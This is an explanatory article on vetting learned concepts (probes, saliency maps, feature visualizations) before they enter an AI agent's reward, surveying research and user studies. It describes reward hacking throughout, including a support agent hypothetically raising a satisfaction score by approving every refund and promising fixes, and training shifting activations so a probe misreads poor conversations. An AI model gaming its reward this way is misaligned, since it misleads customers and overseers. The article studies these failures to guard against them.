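# Human inspection of learned concepts before they enter an AI agent's objective

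## What it means to vet a concept before an agent optimizes for it

An AI system that learns from data learns distinctions that nobody defined for it. A network trained on conversations may separate angry messages from calm ones, or true claims from false ones, because the difference helps with its training task. Such a distinction is a learned concept, whether or not people have a word for it. Instead of writing a rule for good behavior, developers can take a concept the network already has and train the system to bring about more of it. If they have misread the concept, the system will pursue something they did not intend, and a more capable system will pursue it more effectively.

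One proposed safeguard against this is an inspection gate, where people must approve a learned concept before it can influence what developers train or build a system to pursue. The inspectors study the concept through pictures, examples or small diagnostic models, decide what it means, and admit it or hold it back.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that answers support requests. Inside the agent's network, engineers find a quantity that is high in conversations that end well and low in those that end badly. They name it "the user is satisfied" and want to reward the agent for raising it, since few customers fill in surveys. The quantity may track satisfaction, or it may track the word "thanks", politeness, or the silence of customers who have given up. Someone has to decide whether to include it in the reward, even though these mostly occurred together in past conversations and are therefore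 hard to tell apart.

### Concepts, rewards and the tools for reading them

An agent's objective is whatever its training or planning optimizes for. Here the objective is a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or output, and training adjusts the agent to increase that score. When an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted, researchers call this reward hacking.

A network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. The engineers would probably build their detector as a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. They would collect conversations that people have marked as satisfied or dissatisfied, record the activations for each, and fit a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that separates the two groups. A working probe shows that the activations carry information correlated with satisfaction, but not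 that the network uses this information or which of several correlated things the formula detects.

A saliency map marks the parts of an input said to have mattered most for the output. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) explains that it shows which pixels mattered most in classifying an image. For the support agent, it would highlight words in the customer's messages.

Networks tend to spread a concept over many units, which makes single units hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. The engineers find a feature that is active in happy conversations and then must work out what to call it, rather than starting from the word "satisfied".

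Inspectors usually vet a concept by looking at top-activating examples, the real inputs that activate a feature most strongly. For image networks, they can also use feature visualization, which generates a synthetic picture that activates one unit as strongly as possible. In automated labeling, a language model describes the feature from its top examples, and a score measures how well the description predicts new activations. A concept bottleneck is a different design, in which the model must make its decision through a list of named concepts that people can read and edit. To test whether any of these aids works, researchers can plant a fault in a model and count how often inspectors find it.

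### What the inspector has to establish

Approval of the satisfaction detector rests on answers to four questions:

1. What does the concept respond to on ordinary inputs?
2. How does it extend to unfamiliar ones?
3. How will it affect the objective?
4. Does it keep its meaning while the system trains on it?

On ordinary inputs, the usual problem is that the classifier has learned a shortcut, a cue that matches the intended concept in the training data but not elsewhere. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) cites a medical classifier that appeared to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but was actually detecting the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. It was therefore useless for untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. An inspector could have caught this by testing the classifier on X-rays from such patients, but examples that separate the cue from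 the concept are not always available. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) recounts a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had made microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. A classifier sorted the bugs with remarkable accuracy by the size of the air bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day. If every slide of one kind came from the same day, inspecting the whole collection would not have shown whether the classifier was recognizing the bugs or the bubbles.

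Such readings can give different results on unfamiliar inputs. In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, who cowrote *Concept Extrapolation*, gives a toy example similar to the satisfaction detector. An AI gets its reward from images in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad", so the reward could refer to either the expression or the text. Once the AI can change the text, it produces unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. An inspector who had seen only the original images would have had no reason to prefer one reading to the other, and probably would not have noticed that there were two.

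Even if the detector measures satisfaction perfectly, the objective that uses it can still be bad. Taylor and colleagues quote a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. A support agent rewarded for satisfaction alone could approve every refund and assure each customer that the fault will be gone by tomorrow. The customers really would be satisfied, but only until the next day. The inspector therefore needs to know the concept's weight in the objective, what other terms the objective includes, and what the agent can do. Simply adding the scores for several concepts is risky because a very high score on one can offset disastrous scores on the others. Thresholds and diminishing returns limit this.

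The last question arises because a probe reads an agent's activations, and training changes them. An agent trained to raise the probe's score can do so by satisfying more customers, but training can also shift its activations until the probe scores the same poor conversation as "satisfied". The probe then no longer detects what the inspectors approved. Even without pressure to raise the score, an agent's concepts will change as it keeps learning. Researchers disagree about whether to train on probe readings at all.

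### Where the proposal comes from

Taylor and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the kind of concept that ought to pass vetting, which they called a conservative concept. They did not propose a vetting step. In their example, a system learns "screwdriver" from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then has to manufacture some screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two sets probably admits edge cases such as extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The narrowest rule admits only the 10,000 originals, and since the system cannot copy any of them exactly, it makes nothing. A conservative concept lies between these and yields fairly average screwdrivers.

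Optimizing for a classifier's highest confidence leads to edge cases, because the training set rarely contains the negative examples that matter there. Adding strange examples with correct labels helps only partly, since the networks of the time still failed on other examples after each round. One suggestion was for the system to count only unambiguous cases as positive and ask people about the rest. A support agent built this way would find a conversation in which the customer wrote "thanks" but the fault remained, and ask a person to label it. That one label would rule out "the customer said thanks" as the meaning of the concept. The difficulty is getting the system to notice that it lacks such a conversation.

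Armstrong's work starts from the point at which a concept stops working. Franklin and colleagues call this breakdown model splintering. They call the remedy concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart because the other features of death followed. A police AI using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons. On this view, nearly every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features, and its label is useful only while those features stay correlated.

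Armstrong told AXRP that his group built a benchmark in which the AI, when it finds that two features no longer go together, produces several candidates for what its reward might have meant. An inspector could then choose between "smiling face" and "the word happy", which is easier than approving one unexamined reading. However, the list of candidates depends on what the system has seen. Armstrong gives the example of an image of one handwritten zero above another, labeled "zero", and a pair of ones labeled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower, but the data support hundreds, since any curve of any digit would be enough to classify the images. Only further images, including unlabeled ones, show which of these features can occur separately. Armstrong does not think theory settles whether extrapolation can succeed in general. He believes that "actual people being happy"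 is a fairly easy hypothesis to reach from videos of happy people, but says he has not proven it.

The proposal closest to an inspection gate comes from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on the possibility that future AI will resemble the brain's learning algorithms. In such a system, one part learns how the world works and another assigns value to thoughts, so a plan becomes attractive through the concepts it contains. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) summarizes his 2023 plan, in which developers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the system's world-model, set its value very high by hand, and keep later learning from eroding it. If they locate the concept by noting which units are active when someone in a video says the words, they may instead have found "a person saying 'human flourishing'". Byrnes would therefore have them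 check the candidate before setting its value, by studying when the units are active and what they connect to.

He also considers a second safeguard, a monitor that watches for signs that the system's concepts are breaking down and, when they do, marks any plan the system is considering as bad. A very cautious system might never act. Its developers would then reduce the caution until the system did useful work, and nobody could be sure that the remaining caution was enough.

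*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* lists the plan as one of two that stand out as specific and practical. Byrnes has grown more pessimistic about it, partly for a reason that applies directly to human inspectors. When a person asks whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, she consults her own sense of what is good, so the concept seems to her to extend well to almost anything. The system has learned only a bundle of associations with no link to that sense. An inspector who reads the label "satisfied" is likely to make the same mistake and assume that, in new cases, the concept matches what she would count as satisfaction. To the objection that language models already give sensible answers about outlandish scenarios, Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those scenarios were never really unfamiliar. A commenter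 on his post countered that models such as Claude reason in detail about fairly new situations, using moral intuitions they acquired from somewhere. They disagree about how much of human moral judgment a system can absorb from culture, and how much depends on innate social reactions that it lacks. What a support agent can absorb from culture may well be enough for its work.

Byrnes's other reason is that the concept keeps changing as the system learns, even after a value has been attached to it. If the reward keeps correcting the system's desires, it encourages reward hacking, because the corrections fit the system to the reward's errors as well as to what the reward was meant to encourage. If the corrections stop, the approved concept can drift. Byrnes's *My AGI safety research*, written in December 2025, still lists this conflict with continuous learning among his top concerns about the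 plan. A check that people make only once, before training, has the same problem.

A simpler idea from online discussion is to make a person's scores part of the objective. To evaluate a possible future, the system sends a person a description and waits for a numerical score. People may refuse to score any description that is too long or too vague to judge, which pushes the system to describe futures in terms they understand. Critics objected that a description can earn a high score by leaving out the bad parts or by being worded persuasively. They also objected that the system must already have learned concepts that people can recognize, and that the refusal rule would exclude every concept people lack, including useful ones. Because people answer slowly, the system would also have to learn a fast approximation to their scores and plan with that. The approximation is itself a learned concept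 that needs vetting.

The people who supply the labels have concepts of their own. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* examines inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's reward, or what they value, from how they act. A system that ignores the person's simplified picture of the task can get the reward badly wrong. In a small grid world, agents that inferred both the picture and the reward did better than agents that inferred the reward alone, and human participants' inferences were much closer to those of the joint method. In the support case, staff who marked old conversations as "satisfied" may have meant that the ticket was closed. A probe fitted to their labels could reproduce that meaning, and an inspector who used the word the same way would approve it.

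### What a clean sample is worth

The most natural inspection is to check examples, and its value depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the detector scores each reply that the agent drafts. The inspectors draw 300 drafts at random, establish for each whether the customer would really have been satisfied, and find that the detector was right every time. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

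(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A spotless inspection is therefore still compatible with an error rate of about 1 percent. (As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of examples.) For counting satisfied customers that would be excellent. An optimizer, however, does not take drafts as they come. Let the agent write 100 drafts and send the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1 percent of drafts are false positives, which the detector rates as satisfying although they are not, and that these outscore every genuine success. The agent then sends a false positive whenever the batch contains at least one:

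1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The detector is wrong about 1 percent of drafts but 63 percent of the replies that customers receive. The table gives the result for other error rates and batch sizes.

| False positives among drafts | Clean random examples needed to establish this bound | Best of 10 is false | Best of 100 is false | Best of 1,000 is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
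| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

On these assumptions, the inspectors need about 58 clean random examples for every draft in the batch to keep the chance of sending a false positive below 5 percent. They need about 5,800 examples for a batch of 100 drafts and about 58 million for a search over a million drafts.

Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. One percent is the highest error rate consistent with the clean sample at 95 percent confidence, and the true rate may be zero. An inspector who initially considered every error rate equally likely would, after 300 clean examples, estimate a 25 percent chance of at least one false positive in the next 100 drafts. Assuming that false positives outscore everything else is also a worst case. If their scores had the same distribution as those of genuine successes, and half of all drafts were genuine successes,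 the winning draft would be a false positive only about 2 percent of the time.

There is reason to expect a result nearer the bad end. Franklin and colleagues describe the mechanism as Goodhart's law, in which selecting for a proxy selects both for the true goal and for the difference between the proxy and the goal. If the detector responds to "thanks", a draft written to elicit that word can score higher than one that patiently fixes the fault. The calculation also makes inspection look more reliable by assuming that the inspectors' verdicts are correct, that the drafts are independent, and that the agent keeps drawing from the pool they sampled. But training changes the agent so that high-scoring drafts become common, including kinds that were too rare to appear in a sample of 300.

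Inspectors can do much better by searching for high scores themselves. They could generate three batches of 100 drafts and read only the top scorer in each. If 1 percent of drafts are false positives that outscore the rest, the chance that all three top scorers are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so three judgments are as likely to reveal the problem as 300 judgments of random drafts. The advantage does not depend on this worst case, because the top scorers are the drafts the agent would send, and inspecting them measures the error rate that matters. If 300 top scorers from batches of 100 are all genuine, inspectors can bound the rate of false replies at 1 percent, whatever the pattern of scores. In the worst case, random examples would give the same assurance only after about 30,000 human judgments.

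A search of this kind gives assurance only about selection of the same strength from the same pool. An agent that later picks from a million drafts, or changes through training, will reach outputs that the inspectors' search never produced. Top-activating examples from existing data give even less assurance, since they come from a search over what people happened to write, not what the agent could write. A stronger search also makes the inspector's work harder because it brings up odd examples, and Taylor and colleagues warned that people may struggle to judge such cases correctly.

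## Saliency maps tested on networks and on people

Inspectors can learn how often a detector is right by checking examples, but not what it responded to. Saliency maps are meant to show this by highlighting parts of the input. If a map of a support conversation highlighted the word "thanks", the inspectors would suspect a shortcut, but they would be inclined to approve the detector if the map highlighted the customer's report that the fault was gone. Either reaction is sound only if the map depends on what the network learned and people draw the right conclusion from it. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on image classifiers.

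### Gradients and occlusion

A classifier gives an image *x* a score *S*(*x*) for each class. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one of these scores with respect to the image:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

The gradient of a network's score for an image has one number per pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. Software draws these numbers as a picture, often ignoring their signs. For a linear model with two inputs, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), which is everything the model has learned.

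A network is not linear, so its gradient describes only the effect of small changes around one input, and it can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU, a standard component of networks, turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, even though the output depends only on *x*.

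Several variants are meant to improve on the plain gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient, which produces cleaner pictures. GradCAM takes the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels and produces a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

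Software can make an occlusion map without computing a gradient. It blurs one patch of the image, runs the network again, records how much the score changes, and repeats this across the image. Because blurring a patch is a large change, occlusion can detect an input that matters even where the gradient is zero. However, the map depends on the patch's size and what replaces it, and a partly blurred image may be unlike anything in the training data.

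### Destroying what the network learned

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained network's output layer with random numbers and recomputed the map for the same image. They then randomized the next layer down, and so on to the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomized single layers and left the rest intact.

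In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, since it has learned no real connection between images and labels. They compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized. Even for a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its pixel scores were soon unrelated to the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird after several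 steps of randomization.

A guided backpropagation map that neatly outlines a bird doesn't help an inspector tell whether the network has learned about birds, because the same outline would appear if it had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues obtained very similar pictures from an edge detector, an image-processing routine that uses no trained network. They traced part of the resemblance to the network's architecture. In a network with one layer of small filters, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are switched on. That pattern is constant across a uniform surface and changes at an edge, so edges show up even when the weights are random.

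### Disputes over the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients in *A Note about "Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter ..."*, a reply to the workshop paper that preceded *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The method gives a score of zero to every pixel that matches the blank image, here a black one. Nearly 80 percent of a typical digit image is black, so any two maps of it share many zeros, which raises the rank correlation that the workshop paper used to compare maps. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the image by random numbers. When they kept the signs of the scores, it fell to zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore reports correlations both with and without signs. This corrects the measurement, but an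 inspector looks at the picture drawn from the scores, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that a carelessly drawn picture can lose information the scores contain.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed failures on the sanity checks on the choice of images. A picture of a digit contains nothing else, so even an untrained network's map could reasonably highlight the digit. They built tasks in which the correct map was known in advance, much as other researchers plant shortcuts in a model to test its inspectors. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they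 worry that well-chosen tasks make the test so easy that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

The scoring also has a problem. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of random noise get excellent scores, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also showed why a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the map. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, did better than plain gradients at finding the regions that changed the network's output when blurred.

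Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the original test that keep its principle. One averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of an image before making the comparison, which removes much of the noise. The other randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. They tried ten methods on four combinations of network and data, and no method was consistently best. Researchers still use the original test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied it to a method that explains why a network places two images close together or far apart. Randomizing layers cumulatively produced maps whose correlations with the original map were between −0.18 and 0.30, but randomizing one particular layer alone left a correlation of 0.92.

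Given these objections, a failed test is a reason to suspect a method but doesn't prove it useless. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights. If the map highlights "thanks", an inspector still can't tell from a passed test whether the detector responds to gratitude or to the end of a conversation, where people usually write the word.

### What people conclude from a map

GradCAM passed the randomization tests, so studies of its users show what people can do with a map that depends on the network. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 online workers each. The studies tested two heat maps, GradCAM and BagNet, and two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which justify a prediction by matching parts of the image to patches from training photographs. Some studies used bird species and others used broader ImageNet categories. The researchers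 hid the names of the predicted classes so participants had to rely on the explanation instead of what they knew about birds.

In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They believed most of the correct predictions, but on average they also believed 60 percent of the wrong ones. The last column of the table gives the chance that a prediction is correct when a participant believes it, calculated from these rates and assuming that half of all predictions are correct.

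| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Chance that a believed prediction is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 57% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 58% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51% |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 56% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 51% |

Approval by one of these participants was therefore little more reliable than a coin toss. Vetting a concept differs from judging single predictions, and an inspector would have more time and more than one map. But people tended to accept whatever came with an explanation, and the same tendency in an inspector could let flawed concepts through.

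The second task gave participants four candidate predictions for the same image, each with its own map, and asked which was correct. Guessing would have given 25 percent. With GradCAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the network's own prediction was right and 26.4 percent when it was wrong. The maps therefore helped people confirm the network's correct predictions, but didn't help them find the right answer when the network was mistaken. Participants still valued the explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

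*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to grade vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding the similarity scores that the patch-matching models use. These criticisms apply mainly to the tests of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree and do not affect the results for heat maps. A separate study with a different design also found that heat maps gave little benefit on difficult images.

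Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay participants an image, the label a network had given it, and the network's confidence, and asked them whether the label was right. Some saw nothing more, while others also saw a saliency map or the three training images of the predicted class that most resembled the input. Another group saw a heat map from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

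On ImageNet pictures, participants with no explanation were right 72.4 percent of the time. GradCAM users scored 72.6 percent and users of the map that ignored the classifier scored 72.1 percent, so people did about equally well whether or not their map contained information about the network. Those who saw similar training images scored 76.1 percent. Two thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent. No group reached 67 percent on pictures of dog breeds, which few lay people can tell apart. Participants without an explanation did best on these, with 61.7 percent, while those who saw similar images scored 57.2 percent.

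Maps did help with ordinary images. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed their results without the pictures they had altered to fool the network, weighting the rest to match their real frequencies. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted confident predictions was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8 percent, and adding a heat map raised this to as much as 88.8 percent. Earlier studies that the paper cites found similar benefits in judging film reviews, spotting fake reviews and predicting low blood oxygen from medical records. In some of this work, however, people improved because explanations made them more willing to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. That raises accuracy when the AI is usually right, but an inspector has to find the cases where it is wrong.

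Even among 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who used GradCAM were right less often (68 percent) than the six who used similar images (77 percent), though these groups are too small to settle much. Automatic quality scores cannot replace studies with people. Researchers commonly score a map by how well it overlaps with the object in the picture, but in both *HIVE* and the study by Nguyen and colleagues, these scores barely predicted how well people did.

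*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) tested whether people can read a saliency map at all, which an inspector needs to do before judging whether the network is using the right part of the image. It showed 200 people from 21 countries maps of photographs that contained at least two kinds of object. Each map came from a text prompt that the participants could not see, and they had to name the object the prompt referred to.

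### Feeling that one understands

People who have seen an explanation may also overrate how much they learned from it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

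One suggested cause is that people who can name a device's parts assume they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related confusion between knowing what a device does and knowing how it does it. An inspector who can say that a feature "detects satisfaction" has a name and a function for it, and can easily mistake these for an explanation of what activates it.

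Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in users of AI explanations. Their participants, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, played private lenders on a loan platform and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about the borrower. Shading in each cell showed how much that fact had raised or lowered the prediction compared with the average, much as a saliency map scores pixels. The researchers asked participants how well they understood the model, tested them, and asked again. Participants felt they understood less after the test.

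Each shaded row correctly explained one prediction, but participants had to work out the model's general behavior themselves. A fact that raised the risk for one borrower could have little effect for another, depending on the other facts, and the shading did not show this. Chromik and colleagues also cite research in which data scientists and engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them to find faults. In *HIVE*, participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and at 3.5 after seeing their scores.

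An inspector's confidence is therefore a poor reason to approve a concept, but a short test could make that confidence more informative. Before approving the satisfaction detector, inspectors could try to predict its scores on 20 new conversations, including some where the customer says "thanks" but the fault hasn't been fixed. If they can't predict the scores, they don't know what the detector measures.

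### Maps of a learned reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied saliency maps to objectives. They trained networks to predict the reward in simple games from examples of skilled play, using the true rewards as labels. This is easier than learning from human judgments, which contain mistakes. They then used the maps to guess what each network had learned, and tested the guesses with counterfactual inputs, which were handmade situations that might never occur in play.

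In the first game, an agent moves around a small grid and receives a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block, which sits in one of two corners. The learned reward function takes an image from before each move and one from after it. A correct function must use the first image to locate the goal, because the agent hides the block when it covers it. But the gradient map showed that the learned function depended almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that it was giving a reward whenever no goal block was visible.

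The counterfactual inputs confirmed this. When the researchers deleted the goal block, the function gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they placed blocks in both corners and put the agent on one of them, the reward was close to 0. With many blocks on the grid, it was strongly negative. The researchers needed these edited scenes to identify the function's rule because the saliency map showed only which parts of the grid affected the reward.

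An inspector would have been right to reject this reward function as a statement of the goal. Yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a new version of the game with two goals. In that version, the learned reward was about 0 for standing on a goal and slightly negative everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best available move. Michaud and colleagues point out that this success depends on what the agent can do. If the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent following the learned reward would go to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

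Researchers used occlusion maps to examine learned reward functions for two Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the learned reward depended mostly on the position of the ball. In the submarine game Seaquest, it depended on the score display at the edge of the screen. The results differed because Seaquest updates the display at the moment it gives the reward, while Breakout does so one step later, too late to help with the prediction. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout reward function worked as before and the Seaquest one became much noisier, as the maps had suggested.

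The maps were a worse guide to how agents would perform. An inspector would probably have approved the Breakout reward and rejected the one for Seaquest. But with the display in place, agents that trained on the learned Breakout reward earned 39 percent as many points as agents that trained on the true one, and the figure for Seaquest was 41 percent. Without the display, the Seaquest figure was 58 percent, although the function had lost its main cue. (A Pong-playing agent has since shown that sensible-looking maps can accompany a shortcut.)

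A saliency map gives equal weight to every change in a network's output, but an agent's behavior changes only when a different action looks best. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes all the outputs but not the best behavior. Swapping the rewards of the two best outcomes may barely change the outputs, but it makes the agent pursue the wrong outcome. Michaud and colleagues therefore recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses and edited inputs to test them, and they warn that engineers could take false comfort from either. For the satisfaction detector, inspectors would also need to train a trial agent on it and read the replies the agent learns to write.

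## Feature visualizations and example images tested on people

A saliency map explains one input at a time, so the inspector has to work out the unit's general rule. Feature visualizations and top-activating examples give more direct evidence of that rule by showing inputs that activate the unit strongly. For the satisfaction detector, these would be the conversations it scores highest, or a synthetic conversation that scores even higher. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on image classifiers, by measuring how well people who have seen the images can predict what a unit will do.

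### From noise to a picture

Software makes a feature visualization by starting with an image *x* of random noise. Let *a*(*x*) be the unit's activation. (The unit is usually a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image, and *a*(*x*) is their average.) The software moves the pixels a small step of size *η* along the gradient of *a*(*x*), which raises the activation, and repeats this thousands of times:

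*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that an image optimized only to activate a unit fills with noise and fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network.

To get a readable picture, researchers regularize the image, which means they push it toward looking natural. They can penalize sharp differences between neighboring pixels, though this also suppresses real edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. This gives the most photographic pictures, but an inspector may not be able to tell which parts reflect the unit and which come from the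 second model.

Regularization can mislead inspectors, because an agent rewarded for raising a unit's activation has no reason to keep its images natural. If the agent controls the pixels, it may well produce the noise that the regularizer removed from the visualization the inspectors approved.

A single picture may also show only part of what a unit responds to. One visualization by Olah and colleagues seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images for the same unit, optimizing them also to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar color and texture. Another unit responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, a combination people have no word for.

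Instead of generating synthetic images, inspectors could look up the photographs that activate a unit most. Synthetic images are meant to separate what activates the unit from what merely accompanies it in photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably all show birds, so they would also contain beaks, claws and sky. A synthetic image should contain only the feathers. However, Olah and colleagues acknowledge that optimization generally yields only extreme examples, while a dataset has examples at every level of activation.

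### Picking the image that activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared feature visualizations with natural example images in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier familiar from earlier work on feature visualization. For each unit, participants saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one strongly activating and one weakly activating, and picked the one they thought activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

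Ten people who knew about such networks took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 percent with photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a simple baseline. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

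The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72 percent with synthetic images and 91 percent with photographs. With only one strongly activating reference image instead of the full set, the scores were 64 and 73 percent. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones, so the attractive pictures in publications do not seem to be a misleading selection.

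The example photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that we explain a network to understand how it treats natural inputs. That is a fair reply for a classifier that will only see photographs, but it is weaker for a concept in an agent's objective, because optimization can lead the agent to inputs that resemble no photograph.

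A larger problem for an inspector is that people can do well on this task with the wrong concept in mind. Someone who believes that the feather unit detects birds will choose correctly whenever the strong image shows a feathered bird and the weak one shows neither feathers nor a bird. The mistake would show only on an image such as one of a feather duster, and the extremes of a dataset may contain no such image. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and did not know how the participants had done it.

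### Covering part of an image

A person who knows which part of a photograph activates a unit should be able to predict the effect of covering that part. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of each, one with a square placed where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where it lowered it least. The square's sides were 40 percent as long as the image's. Participants picked the version that they thought activated the unit more.

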